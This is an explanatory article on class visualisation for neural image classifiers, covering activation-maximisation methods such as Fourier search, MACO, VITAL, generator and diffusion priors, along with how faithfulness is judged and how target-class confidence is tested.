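# Testing whether images synthesised from a neural image classifier truly show the target class

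## What class visualisation is, and what it means for an image to show a class

Class visualisation is a technique for generating an image from a trained image classifier. A program starts with a blank or random image and gradually changes its pixels until the classifier responds strongly to one chosen class, such as "banana" or "sheep". This search is called *activation maximisation*. The chosen class is the *target class*, and the classifier used to generate the image is the *source classifier*. People read the finished image as a record of what the classifier learned about the target class. The broader term *feature visualisation* covers the same procedure applied to any unit or direction inside a neural network.

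A classifier can respond strongly to an image because of an object, the object's surface texture, its usual background, or a pattern that no person would notice, so a synthesised image may not show what it appears to show. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what a classifier computes and what the search maximises.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each class. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm uses labelled photographs to adjust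 the weights until the right class tends to score highest.

The raw score that the last layer gives a class is its *logit*. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The probability of a class is the classifier's *confidence* in that class.

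Suppose a classifier knows only three classes and gives an image the logits 5 for sheep, 3 for dog and 1 for cow. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a change to the image lowers the dog and cow logits by 2 each, confidence in sheep rises to 98%, even though the sheep logit is still 5. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so even an image of pure static gets class probabilities that add up to 1.

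### The optimisation problem

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave class visualisation its standard form. Their classifier had learned 1,000 classes from the 1.2 million training photographs of a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For a class $c$ they looked for the image

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

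that is, the image $I$ with the highest logit for $c$, minus a penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

A simple classifier shows what the penalty does. If the logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, there would be no best image without the penalty, because moving the image further in the direction of $w$ would always raise the score. With the penalty, the best image is $I = w/(2\lambda)$. The visualisation is then the classifier's own weights, scaled and laid out as a picture, which is a very direct view of what the classifier has learned.

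A deep network allows no such shortcut. Its logit is a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, with many local peaks, so the program has to climb. It computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value how much a small change would raise the logit, and then takes a small step in that direction:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_t} - 2\lambda I_t\right)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The last term comes from the penalty and pulls every pixel value slightly towards zero. This is ordinary neural-network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

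Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit instead of the confidence because they reasoned that a search for high confidence could succeed by lowering the other classes' logits, as in the sheep example, without adding anything sheep-like. They also tried maximising the confidence and got less distinct pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the logit for the same reason. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image made to raise the logit for hartebeest, an African antelope, tends to raise the logit for the similar-looking impala too, possibly to an even higher value. They prefer to maximise the logarithm of the softmax probability, and suspect that maximising the plain probability gave poor pictures because the optimisation was badly behaved,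 not because it included the other classes.

### One run, from noise to picture

Say the target class is "bee". The program fills an image with random values, which look like coloured static, and passes it through the network. The bee logit is unremarkable. The program then works backwards from that logit to calculate how each of the image's 150,528 colour values should change to raise it, such as slightly more red in one pixel or less blue in another. It makes a fraction of each change and passes the new image through the network again. The image still looks like static to a person, but the bee logit is slightly higher.

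The program then repeats the process. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps to produce a bee image from MobileNet, a small classifier. A program can also stop once the logit passes a chosen threshold. Programs commonly start from noise, but Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training photograph at the end.

The resulting image may look nothing like a bee. The objective rewards a high logit, but no term in it rewards looking like an insect or a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for "bell pepper" without any penalty, which looks like noise even though the network classifies it as a bell pepper. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe the same problem with a banana in *Inceptionism*. Their search worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring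 pixels. Anything that pushes the image towards looking natural is called an *image prior*. The squared-pixel penalty is a weak prior, and later methods use much stronger ones, including entire generative models.

### Three questions in one

Saying that a finished image shows the class can mean three different things. It can mean that the source classifier responds to the image, which can be checked from the logit and the confidence. It can mean that the image contains what the classifier relies on when it recognises the class in real photographs, in which case the visualisation is *faithful*. Or it can mean that an outside judge, either a person or another classifier that took no part in making the image, would recognise the class.

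A classifier and a person can disagree about whether an image shows a class. A classifier can respond strongly to a noisy image as a bell pepper even though people can't recognise a pepper in it. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents many such images, some classified with 99.99% confidence. Classifiers can also miss a class that anyone would recognise in an ordinary photograph, such as a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows well on grass but fail without it.

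An image can be faithful to the classifier without being recognisable as the class, and this odd case is probably the most useful one. The blog AI Weirdness (2018) reported that Microsoft's image-labelling service tagged treeless green hillsides with "sheep" when they contained none, and labelled sheep indoors as cats. If class visualisation on a classifier like this produced a picture of empty grass, an outside judge would reject it because it shows no sheep. The picture would still faithfully show at least part of what drives the label, though the classifier may use wool as well. Discarding it as a failed visualisation would mean losing evidence that the classifier relies on grass to identify sheep.

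An image can also pass with the classifier and with people and still not be faithful. Suppose a classifier picks out bananas by their yellow colour alone, and the image prior is a generative model that can only draw well-formed objects. The search will return a lovely banana. The classifier responds to it and everyone recognises it, but the shape came from the generative model, and the classifier never used it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their survey: with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior, from the network or from both. (They also found that the generator they used could produce quite unnatural images, so the prior is not always this restrictive.)

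Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to check because it is a claim about photographs, and the visualisation is not a photograph. The evidence therefore has to come from outside the visualisation. For example, Nguyen and colleagues studied an image-captioning network, which writes sentences instead of choosing classes. They synthesised images to make it output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches with no birds. That result alone could have been an artefact of the search, so they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, which supports reading the empty branches as faithful.

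Work on other kinds of explanation makes the same distinction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) traces it to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who called an explanation plausible if it satisfies people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), which concerns photographs altered to change a classifier's decision, treats faithfulness as the degree to which the generated image is consistent with what the classifier has learned about its data. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree suits class visualisation too, since an image may capture some of the cues a classifier uses and miss others.

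### Adversarial patterns, spurious features and texture

An *adversarial pattern* strongly changes a network's output for a class, even though people see no sign of that class in the pattern. A well-known example is a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after changes too slight to notice. Attackers find such changes by following gradients. Activation maximisation searches in much the same way, so with a weak image prior it very often finds adversarial patterns too.

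These patterns may be faithful even if a person can't read them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed each training photograph imperceptibly towards some other class and relabelled it as that class, so that the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these images still did well on ordinary test photographs, so the imperceptible changes must have carried real information about the classes. An image prior that makes a synthesised image readable may therefore hide features the classifier uses, as Ilyas and colleagues also conclude.

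But not every adversarial pattern is like this. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish patterns that exploit predictive features of the data from what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Networks trained the same way from a different random start mostly do not share these bugs. A visualisation built on a bug would get a high logit but show almost nothing about how the classifier handles photographs. Both kinds of pattern can look like the same static, and Crawford and colleagues think real cases probably lie on a spectrum between the two.

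A *spurious feature* is something visible that often appears with the class in the training photographs but isn't part of the object, such as the grass around sheep. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses the term slightly more narrowly. It calls a feature merely correlated until the classifier has learned to associate it with the class, spurious after that, and harmful if the feature alone is enough to trigger the class. For example, a feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%, and the paper's visualisation of this cue shows a feeder and no bird. The problem also occurs in newer systems. *SpurLens* (2025) lists such cues for language models that take images, including lily pads for alligators.

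*Texture evidence* is surface pattern, such as fur, spots or the shiny skin of a pepper, rather than the object's overall shape. Unlike a spurious feature, it belongs to the object. An image covered in elephant skin but with no elephant-shaped outline contains real evidence of elephants, though few people would say it shows one. In their review of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant".

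Researchers still disagree about how much classifiers depend on texture in ordinary photographs. The cat-elephant image shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but not how much it needs each cue when they agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time and concluded that convolutional networks, the classic type of image classifier, rely mainly on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that distorting shape and blurring texture may destroy different amounts of useful information. When they compared conditions with similar estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they examined depended more on texture. It is therefore unclear whether a visualisation with plenty of fur but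 few animals represents its classifier accurately.

### What people use the images for

Whether a class visualisation truly shows its class matters because people use these images to find faults in classifiers. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that their dumbbell images always included a muscular arm, and guessed that the network had never been trained on a dumbbell without one. Nguyen and colleagues describe how such images can expose a bug that swaps the colour channels of every input, which accuracy scores would probably not reveal. Neuhaus and colleagues used visualisations to help screen all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One person spent about 13 hours labelling them, and 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained after a second person's check.

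In medicine, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made class visualisations from a model that classifies tissue samples and had pathologists label the images (*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*). The researchers caution against treating the images as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

Many commercial classifiers show auditors only their output probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adapts activation maximisation to this situation. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, the classifier returns its confidence in the target class, and the language model revises the description. The aim is to expose spurious cues without access to the classifier's internals. Because the image generator is a very strong prior, a recognisable picture is almost guaranteed and is, by itself, weak evidence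 about the classifier.

In an audit, a misleading image can suggest a bias that the classifier does not have or hide one that it does. The company under audit may also have an interest in the result. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who controls a network can add a few units that make its visualisations display an arbitrary picture while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses about it, but not to confirm them.

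## How the images are made, and how the method affects the test

Before testing a class visualisation, a tester needs to know which method produced it. With some methods, almost everything in the image comes from the classifier. Others start with photographs of the target class, or with a generative model that could produce images of the class by itself, so a recognisable result is weak evidence about the classifier.

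Most of the methods fit one formula. The program looks for a list of numbers $z$ that solves

$$\max_z \; S_c(g(z)) - \lambda R(z)$$

where $g$ turns the list into an image, $S_c$ is the target class's logit and $R$ is a penalty. In the simplest case $z$ is the pixels themselves and $g$ does nothing. Outside knowledge can enter through $g$, through $R$ or through the starting value of $z$. It can also enter through the person running the search, who chooses the settings and may discard the ugly results.

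### Penalties and random transformations

The squared-pixel penalty of Simonyan and colleagues keeps pixel values small, but it does little to prevent static. A *total variation* penalty works better, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(I) = \sum_{i,j} (I_{i+1,j} - I_{i,j})^2 + (I_{i,j+1} - I_{i,j})^2$$

The penalty is almost zero for a smooth patch of yellow but large for a checkerboard of single pixels. Blurring the image slightly during the search has a similar effect.

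With random transformations, the program shifts, crops or rescales the image at random before each step and computes the score of the altered copy. Over many steps, it raises the average score $\mathbb{E}_\tau[S_c(\tau(I))]$, where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Some patterns raise the logit only when they line up exactly with the network's pixel grid. A shift of two pixels removes their effect, so the average favours patterns that still raise the logit after small shifts.

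Random cropping during the search adds no information about what a banana looks like, but it can affect the composition of the image. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared their method with two older ones, which they ran on random crops averaging about a quarter of the image's size. With crops that small, an image scores well only if most of them contain some evidence for the class. This probably encourages the repetitive patterns that they criticise in the older methods. A picture full of small beaks may therefore result from the cropping rather than from the classifier responding best to many beaks.

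Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) list two other hand-made priors in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. One biases the search towards the centre of the image, so a centred object in the result is not a finding about the classifier. The other starts the search from an average of real images instead of noise. The starting image matters because the search climbs to a nearby peak rather than the highest one. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside an image-generating model, relies on this by starting from a plausible image, so that the search tends to settle in the nearest interpretable maximum. If the starting image is an average of photographs of the target class, it contains information about the class before the search begins.

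### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves. Broad waves capture gradual changes in brightness, and fine waves capture edges and grain. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which determines where its crests are. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into waves, and its inverse converts them back.

Görgün and colleagues trace the standard Fourier method to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017). The search changes the waves instead of the pixels, usually with

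$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where the weights $w$ are larger for broad waves and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This doesn't rule out any image, since $z$ can always compensate for $w$. It changes the route. With plain gradient ascent, doubling a wave's weight makes it move four times as far per step, because the weight counts once in the gradient and again when the program turns $z$ back into pixels. Broad shapes therefore form before fine static does, and the search tends to end on a different peak.

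MACO, short for magnitude-constrained optimisation, is stricter. It fixes every magnitude at the value found in a typical photograph and searches over the phases alone:

$$\max_\varphi \; S_c\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases. The search can no longer raise the logit by adding fine static, because the amount of fine detail is fixed. It can only shift the waves until they line up into edges and shapes. Many different images are still possible, including patterns that nobody can read. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also uses MACO to picture concepts extracted from inside a classifier.

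Neither method contains any information about the target class, since $w$ and $r$ are the same for bananas and zebras. However, MACO gives every image the frequency balance of a photograph, so finding that balance is not evidence that the classifier has learned it.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for a baseline they call MACO, but their appendix describes it as optimising pixels directly while keeping the score stable under simple transformations. Their results for it may therefore provide little evidence about the phase-only method of the same name.

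### Matching the activations of photographs

A search can also compare the network's internal activations for the synthesised image with those for photographs. A layer consists of *channels*, each of which computes one feature at every position, producing a grid of activations.

DeepInversion (Yin and colleagues, 2020) uses numbers that many classifiers already store. Convolutional networks often contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance for each channel, averaged over the training photographs. DeepInversion raises the target class's score while penalising any departure from those values:

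$$R(I) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(I) - \hat\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma^2_l(I) - \hat\sigma^2_l \rVert$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ for the synthesised images, and the hats mark the stored values. The stored values are averages over all the classes, so they contain little information about zebras in particular. They are also part of the classifier, so strictly speaking the method uses no outside information. The main difficulty is that one image has to match the statistics of a whole training set, which is easier for a batch of images made together. Görgün and colleagues found the method very sensitive to batch size. They could not use it on vision transformers, which normally have no batch-normalisation layers.

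VITAL, the paper's own method, replaces the stored averages with real photographs of the target class. It passes 50 of these, picked at random from the training set, through the classifier. For each channel, it sorts each photograph's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists. It then adjusts the synthesised image so that its activations move towards the averaged list, rank by rank.

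In a channel with only four positions, the averaged list for the photographs might be 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 3, meaning that the feature usually appears strongly in one place. If the search has repeated the feature three times, the synthesised image might have activations 0.2, 3, 2.8 and 2.9. Matching by rank gives these positions the targets 0, 3, 0.1 and 0.5, which keep the strongest occurrence in place and weaken the two copies. VITAL avoids repetition this way, but the matching also discards the arrangement of the features, which fits the paper's report that the method has trouble with complex spatial layouts.

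The objective for a class image contains these matching terms and two small pixel penalties, but no term for the target class's logit. The target class affects the image only through the choice of photographs, so if the banana folder contained photographs of sheep, the program would produce an image of a sheep labelled "banana".

High confidence also follows almost automatically. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the last layer averages each channel over all positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages. If every channel in the final block matches its averaged list, every channel average also matches, so every logit equals its mean over the 50 photographs. One of the paper's examples fits this closely, with real tiger photographs getting 86.3% for "tiger" and 13.6% for "tiger cat", and the VITAL image getting 86.1% and 13.8%.

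Görgün and colleagues made two images for the class "agaric", a type of mushroom. They made one by matching the plain activations from mushroom photographs, and the other by first weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the class decision. The weighted image concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spore print. They conclude that the classifier uses only those features, and that an image of the whole mushroom, stem included, is easier for people to read but less faithful to the classifier's reasoning. If so, the stem appeared in the unweighted image because it was in the photographs and the classifier's layers responded to it, even though the decision barely depended on it.

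The VITAL paper objects to generative models because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generative model. The same objection applies to VITAL's own class images. They are useful for showing which properties of the photographs survive in the classifier's activations, but a tester can't assume that the classifier is what makes them recognisable.

### Searching through a generator network

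Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over the short codes that a *generator* network turns into pictures, rather than over pixels. The generator's developers had trained it to reverse CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by rebuilding photographs from the activations they produce in an inner layer of CaffeNet. Training rewarded it for getting close to the original pixel by pixel, for producing similar features in a comparison network, and for making pictures that another network, trained to tell its pictures from real ones, classified as real.

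To visualise a class, the program freezes both networks and changes only the code $y$:

$$\max_y \; S_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

The best penalty weight was small, at 0.005. The program also clips each entry of the code to the range of activations that real photographs produce. The method can only produce images that the generator can draw.

The generator needs no class labels, but it has learned from over a million photographs how objects in the ImageNet classes look. With the same target classifier, codes from CaffeNet's early layers gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer, where each number depends on the whole image, gave single coherent objects. Whether the picture shows one robin or four therefore depends partly on the generator. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. They also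 picked the settings that gave the best-looking images, which is another way a person's idea of the class can influence the images.

The researchers tested whether the prior, rather than the classifier, determined the pictures. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. To make the altered photographs, they cut images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualised all the classes with the same generator. Ordinary classes often gave coherent, naturally coloured, sharp objects, while altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, depending on the alteration.

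This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force every picture to look normal. It is less informative about the banana problem from the previous section, in which the classifier uses only colour and the generator adds the shape. Each of these classifiers had to distinguish ordinary photographs from altered ones, so training favoured learning the alteration. The experiment therefore shows that features the classifier needs can appear in the generated images, but not that the generator leaves out features the classifier ignores. The comparison was also made by eye, with no count of how many classes showed the effect.

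The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports a second experiment, on why the images for some classes showed patches of texture or off-centre objects. The researchers took five such classes, including school bus and tabby cat, and moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into separate classes. A classifier trained on the split classes gave standard views for the new ones, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows. In the original training set, only 2% of the school bus photographs showed a standard view, against 31% for table lamp, a class that did give standard views. The proportion can't be the whole explanation, though, because cup, at 18%, failed to give standard views, while joystick, at 19%, often gave them.

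The supplement also describes overfitted classifiers, trained on 10% and 25% of the photographs until they made no training errors. They classified only 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly. Their visualisations were worse than those of a classifier with 57.4% accuracy, but still recognisable. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator works with networks other than the one it was built for, but it also means a poor classifier can produce a recognisable picture.

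Images made with the generator can still show context that the classifier has learned. During one classifier's training, the images for "swimming trunks" changed from people against a blue ocean to the garment itself. But a generator trained on photographs can also add context of its own. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argue that grass in a synthesised lawn mower image is evidence that the classifier responds to grass. That inference is safer with a weak prior, because a generator may have learned that mowers and grass appear together.

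A prior can also keep features the classifier has learned out of the images. This generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a missing face is not evidence that the classifier ignores faces. The images were also worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet, although both are accurate classifiers. The cause may be a mismatch between the generator and their architectures, which differ from CaffeNet's, or gradients may pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, if one classifier produces murkier images than another, that doesn't show it has learned less.

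### Diffusion models steered by prompts

A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time until a picture remains. A text prompt steers the result. Stable Diffusion, a common choice, was trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, so it can produce a convincing zebra without using the classifier under test.

DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues, 2024) searches over the prompt. It replaces some of the words with *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that occupy the place of words but need not correspond to any, and adjusts them by gradient ascent. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as

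$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid v)}[s(x)]$$

where $v$ is the prompt, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid v)$ is the range of images that the diffusion model draws for it, and $s$ is the score to raise.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, use real words so that people can read the prompt. The program starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ..." and has BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, propose the missing words. Stable Diffusion draws the sentence and the classifier returns its confidence in the target class. Gradients then flow back through the whole chain to a single adjustable vector, which changes the words that BERT proposes. The program minimises

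$$-\log P_c(I) - \sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the word that has worked best so far in blank $i$ and $s_i(y_i)$ is BERT's probability for it. The second term is there because the gradient from the classifier was too small to steer the search on its own.

A control in the same paper helps separate the two contributions. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers generated 100 images from DEXTER's prompts and another 100 from the bare class name, which uses no guidance from the classifier. They then measured how often the classifier assigned the images to the target class. In the 15 "core" classes, where earlier annotators had judged the classifier's five strongest features to be part of the object, it did so for 86.4% of the bare-name images and 87.9% of DEXTER's. In the other 15 classes, where all five features were spurious, the figures were 43.1% and 63.0%.

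So for the core classes, Stable Diffusion could produce almost the whole result from the class's name alone. For the spurious classes, the classifier's guidance appears to have helped, though results varied widely between classes. In one extreme case, "hockey puck", the classifier recognised none of the images made from the bare name, but 79% of those made after the researchers added a visual cue from DEXTER's written report on the class.

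Carnemolla and colleagues also tried to mislead the search by starting it from a wrong word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier accepted about as many of the final images as before. In another run, where the target class was "patio", the word changed from "head" to "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". This shows that the classifier can guide the search to the right word. But once the prompt contains "patio", Stable Diffusion adds the paving and chairs whether or not the classifier uses them.

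The more informative results are words that the class name wouldn't suggest. One classifier for land birds and water birds was trained on photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. DEXTER's words for land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and its words for water birds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor".

Some of these methods are called data-free, which means only that the user supplies no photographs. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) visualises a classifier's channels with FLUX, a newer image generator. It first draws every class from its name and gives each channel the class name whose picture isolates that channel best. It then adjusts the prompts, penalising those that stray far from these names. Class knowledge therefore enters through both the names and FLUX. The authors acknowledge a "generative prior bias", meaning that the search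 may miss things FLUX can't draw.

Prompt methods also affect the choice of outside judge. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with part of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP is often used to judge synthesised images, but it isn't independent of images made this way.

### The trade-off between a high score and a natural image

Zhou and colleagues put the problem in terms of distributions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the score under study. They work with features inside a network called DINOv3, but the mathematics holds for a class logit too. Instead of one best image, they look for a distribution $q$ of images whose mean score is at least $m$ and which otherwise stays as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

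$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\big(\log q(x) - \log p(x)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all possible images. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

The proof is short. Substituting $q_\beta$ into the definition gives, for any distribution $q$,

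$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\beta)$$

The left side is never negative, so if $q$ has a mean score of at least $m$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \geq \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. When $\beta$ gives $q_\beta$ a mean score of exactly $m$, $q_\beta$ meets this bound, so no other distribution with a mean score of at least $m$ has a smaller KL divergence from $p$.

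The number $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. At $\beta = 0$, the formula gives ordinary natural images. The mean score rises with $\beta$, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring images that $p$ allows.

An invented example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0 to the 90% of natural images that have nothing to do with sheep, 2 to the 9% that show empty grass, and 5 to the 1% that show sheep on grass. It gives 20 to certain static, which has a probability of one in a trillion.

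| | Unrelated | Grass | Sheep on grass | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 90% | 9% | 1% | about 0% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 0.02% |
| $\beta = 2$ | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$ the samples reasonably summarise what raises the score, including the grass, but at $\beta = 2$ nearly every sample is visual static.

If the score is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, setting $\beta = 1$ turns the formula into $p(x)P_c(x)/Z$. This is the distribution of natural images, weighted by how confidently the classifier assigns each one to the class. It is close to what people hope a class visualisation will show.

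Zhou and colleagues derive two criticisms of ordinary maximisation from this. The first is that a penalty is a hidden prior. The image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)} e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, so $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ appears where $p(x)$ should. For the squared-pixel penalty, the hidden prior is an independent bell curve for each pixel. Samples from it are coloured static, so it is not surprising that the method allows static in its images.

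The second criticism is that the most probable image may be nothing like a typical one. Under the squared-pixel prior, for example, the most probable image is completely blank, although virtually every sample looks like static. A search for the single best image can therefore find an extreme that is unlike almost everything else the classifier responds to. In one example, lower-scoring samples for a DINOv3 feature showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball, while the highest-scoring ones consistently showed a tennis ball. This is only one case, and it involves a feature rather than a class output, but it suggests that the highest-scoring image of a class may leave out a background that the classifier also uses.

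Zhou and colleagues object that prompt methods can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces. If no prompt produces $q_\beta$, the images will either be further from natural ones or miss the target score. They accept that this matters less for class outputs, which usually have names, than for internal features, which often don't. A related experiment is more worrying for class visualisation. They held a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while adding an increasingly strong push towards a text description of a shark. The pictures changed completely, which suggests that a classifier's response can stay almost the same while outside guidance determines what the picture shows.

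Their own method steers a diffusion model without a prompt by adding the gradient of the score at each denoising step. It still needs a diffusion model to stand in for $p$. When they replaced one trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces, an automatic quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They admit that a prior of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network uses, which would include the imperceptible but predictive patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. They call an image faithful if it has a high score, but the formula does not guarantee that such an image shows what the classifier relies on in real photographs.

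### Which tests each method weakens

High confidence is a poor test of images made by any of these methods, because the search itself raises the target class's score. VITAL does this by matching the activations of photographs, and the other methods do it directly. The table lists the other tests each method weakens.

| Method | Knowledge from outside the classifier | Later tests it weakens |
|---|---|---|
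| Pixel penalties and random transformations | Neighbouring pixels are similar and small shifts don't matter; nothing about the class, unless the search starts from class photographs | Measures of smoothness; counts of repeated objects |
| Fourier optimisation | Broad waves are stronger than fine ones | Measures of frequency balance, slightly |
| MACO | The magnitudes of a typical photograph | Measures of frequency balance, which it passes by construction |
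| DeepInversion | None beyond the classifier's stored averages over all classes | Comparison of internal activations with those of photographs |
| VITAL | Activations of 50 photographs of the target class | Runner-up class and margin; outside judges, including people; internal activations; object against background |
| Generator network | The look of objects in over a million photographs | Outside judges, including people; shape against texture; planted features that the generator can't draw |
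| Diffusion model with prompts (DiffExplainer, DEXTER) | The look of almost anything with a name, and the link between names and pictures | Outside judges, especially CLIP; people; object against background; planted features that no prompt describes |
| Diffusion model without prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | The look of the photographs that trained the diffusion model | Outside judges, including people; measures of naturalness; adversarial evidence, which the prior suppresses |

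## Confidence in the target class

The simplest test of a finished class visualisation is to feed it back to the source classifier and read the confidence in the target class. If the target was "bee" and the classifier gives "bee" a probability of 97%, the image passes. The test takes seconds and catches some failed images. But a pass is very weak evidence that the image shows a bee, because the search was designed to produce this response.

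### Running the check

The tester should measure the classifier's confidence on the saved image rather than on the optimiser's internal values. During the search, colour values can be fractional or fall outside the range that a screen can display. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to one of 256 levels and clips anything out of range. This can destroy some patterns, and then the image that readers see is not the one that was scored. A lossless format such as PNG avoids further damage from compression.

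The reloaded picture then needs the same resizing, cropping and colour normalisation as the classifier's training photographs, but not the random flips and distortions used to vary the training set. Cropping can change the confidence a lot. In their fooling-image experiments on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image: the centre, the four corners and the mirror images of all five. This test is somewhat harder to pass than one with a single crop, because the pattern has to produce high confidence in several positions.

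One run isn't enough either, because the final image can vary with the random start. In *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, gradient ascent started from the average ImageNet photograph plus very faint noise, and different draws of the noise led to different final images for the same class. A tester should therefore fix the number of random starts and the stopping rule in advance, and report the confidence of every run, because keeping only the highest-scoring image adds another round of optimisation.

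### The baseline from real photographs

A target-class confidence of 90% means little unless it is compared with the classifier's target-class confidence for real photographs of the class, preprocessed in the same way. The photographs should come from outside the training set, because training raises the scores of the images used in it. They should also include photographs that the classifier gets wrong, or the baseline will be too high. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a tester can report, for example, that the synthesised image scored higher than 41 of the 50.

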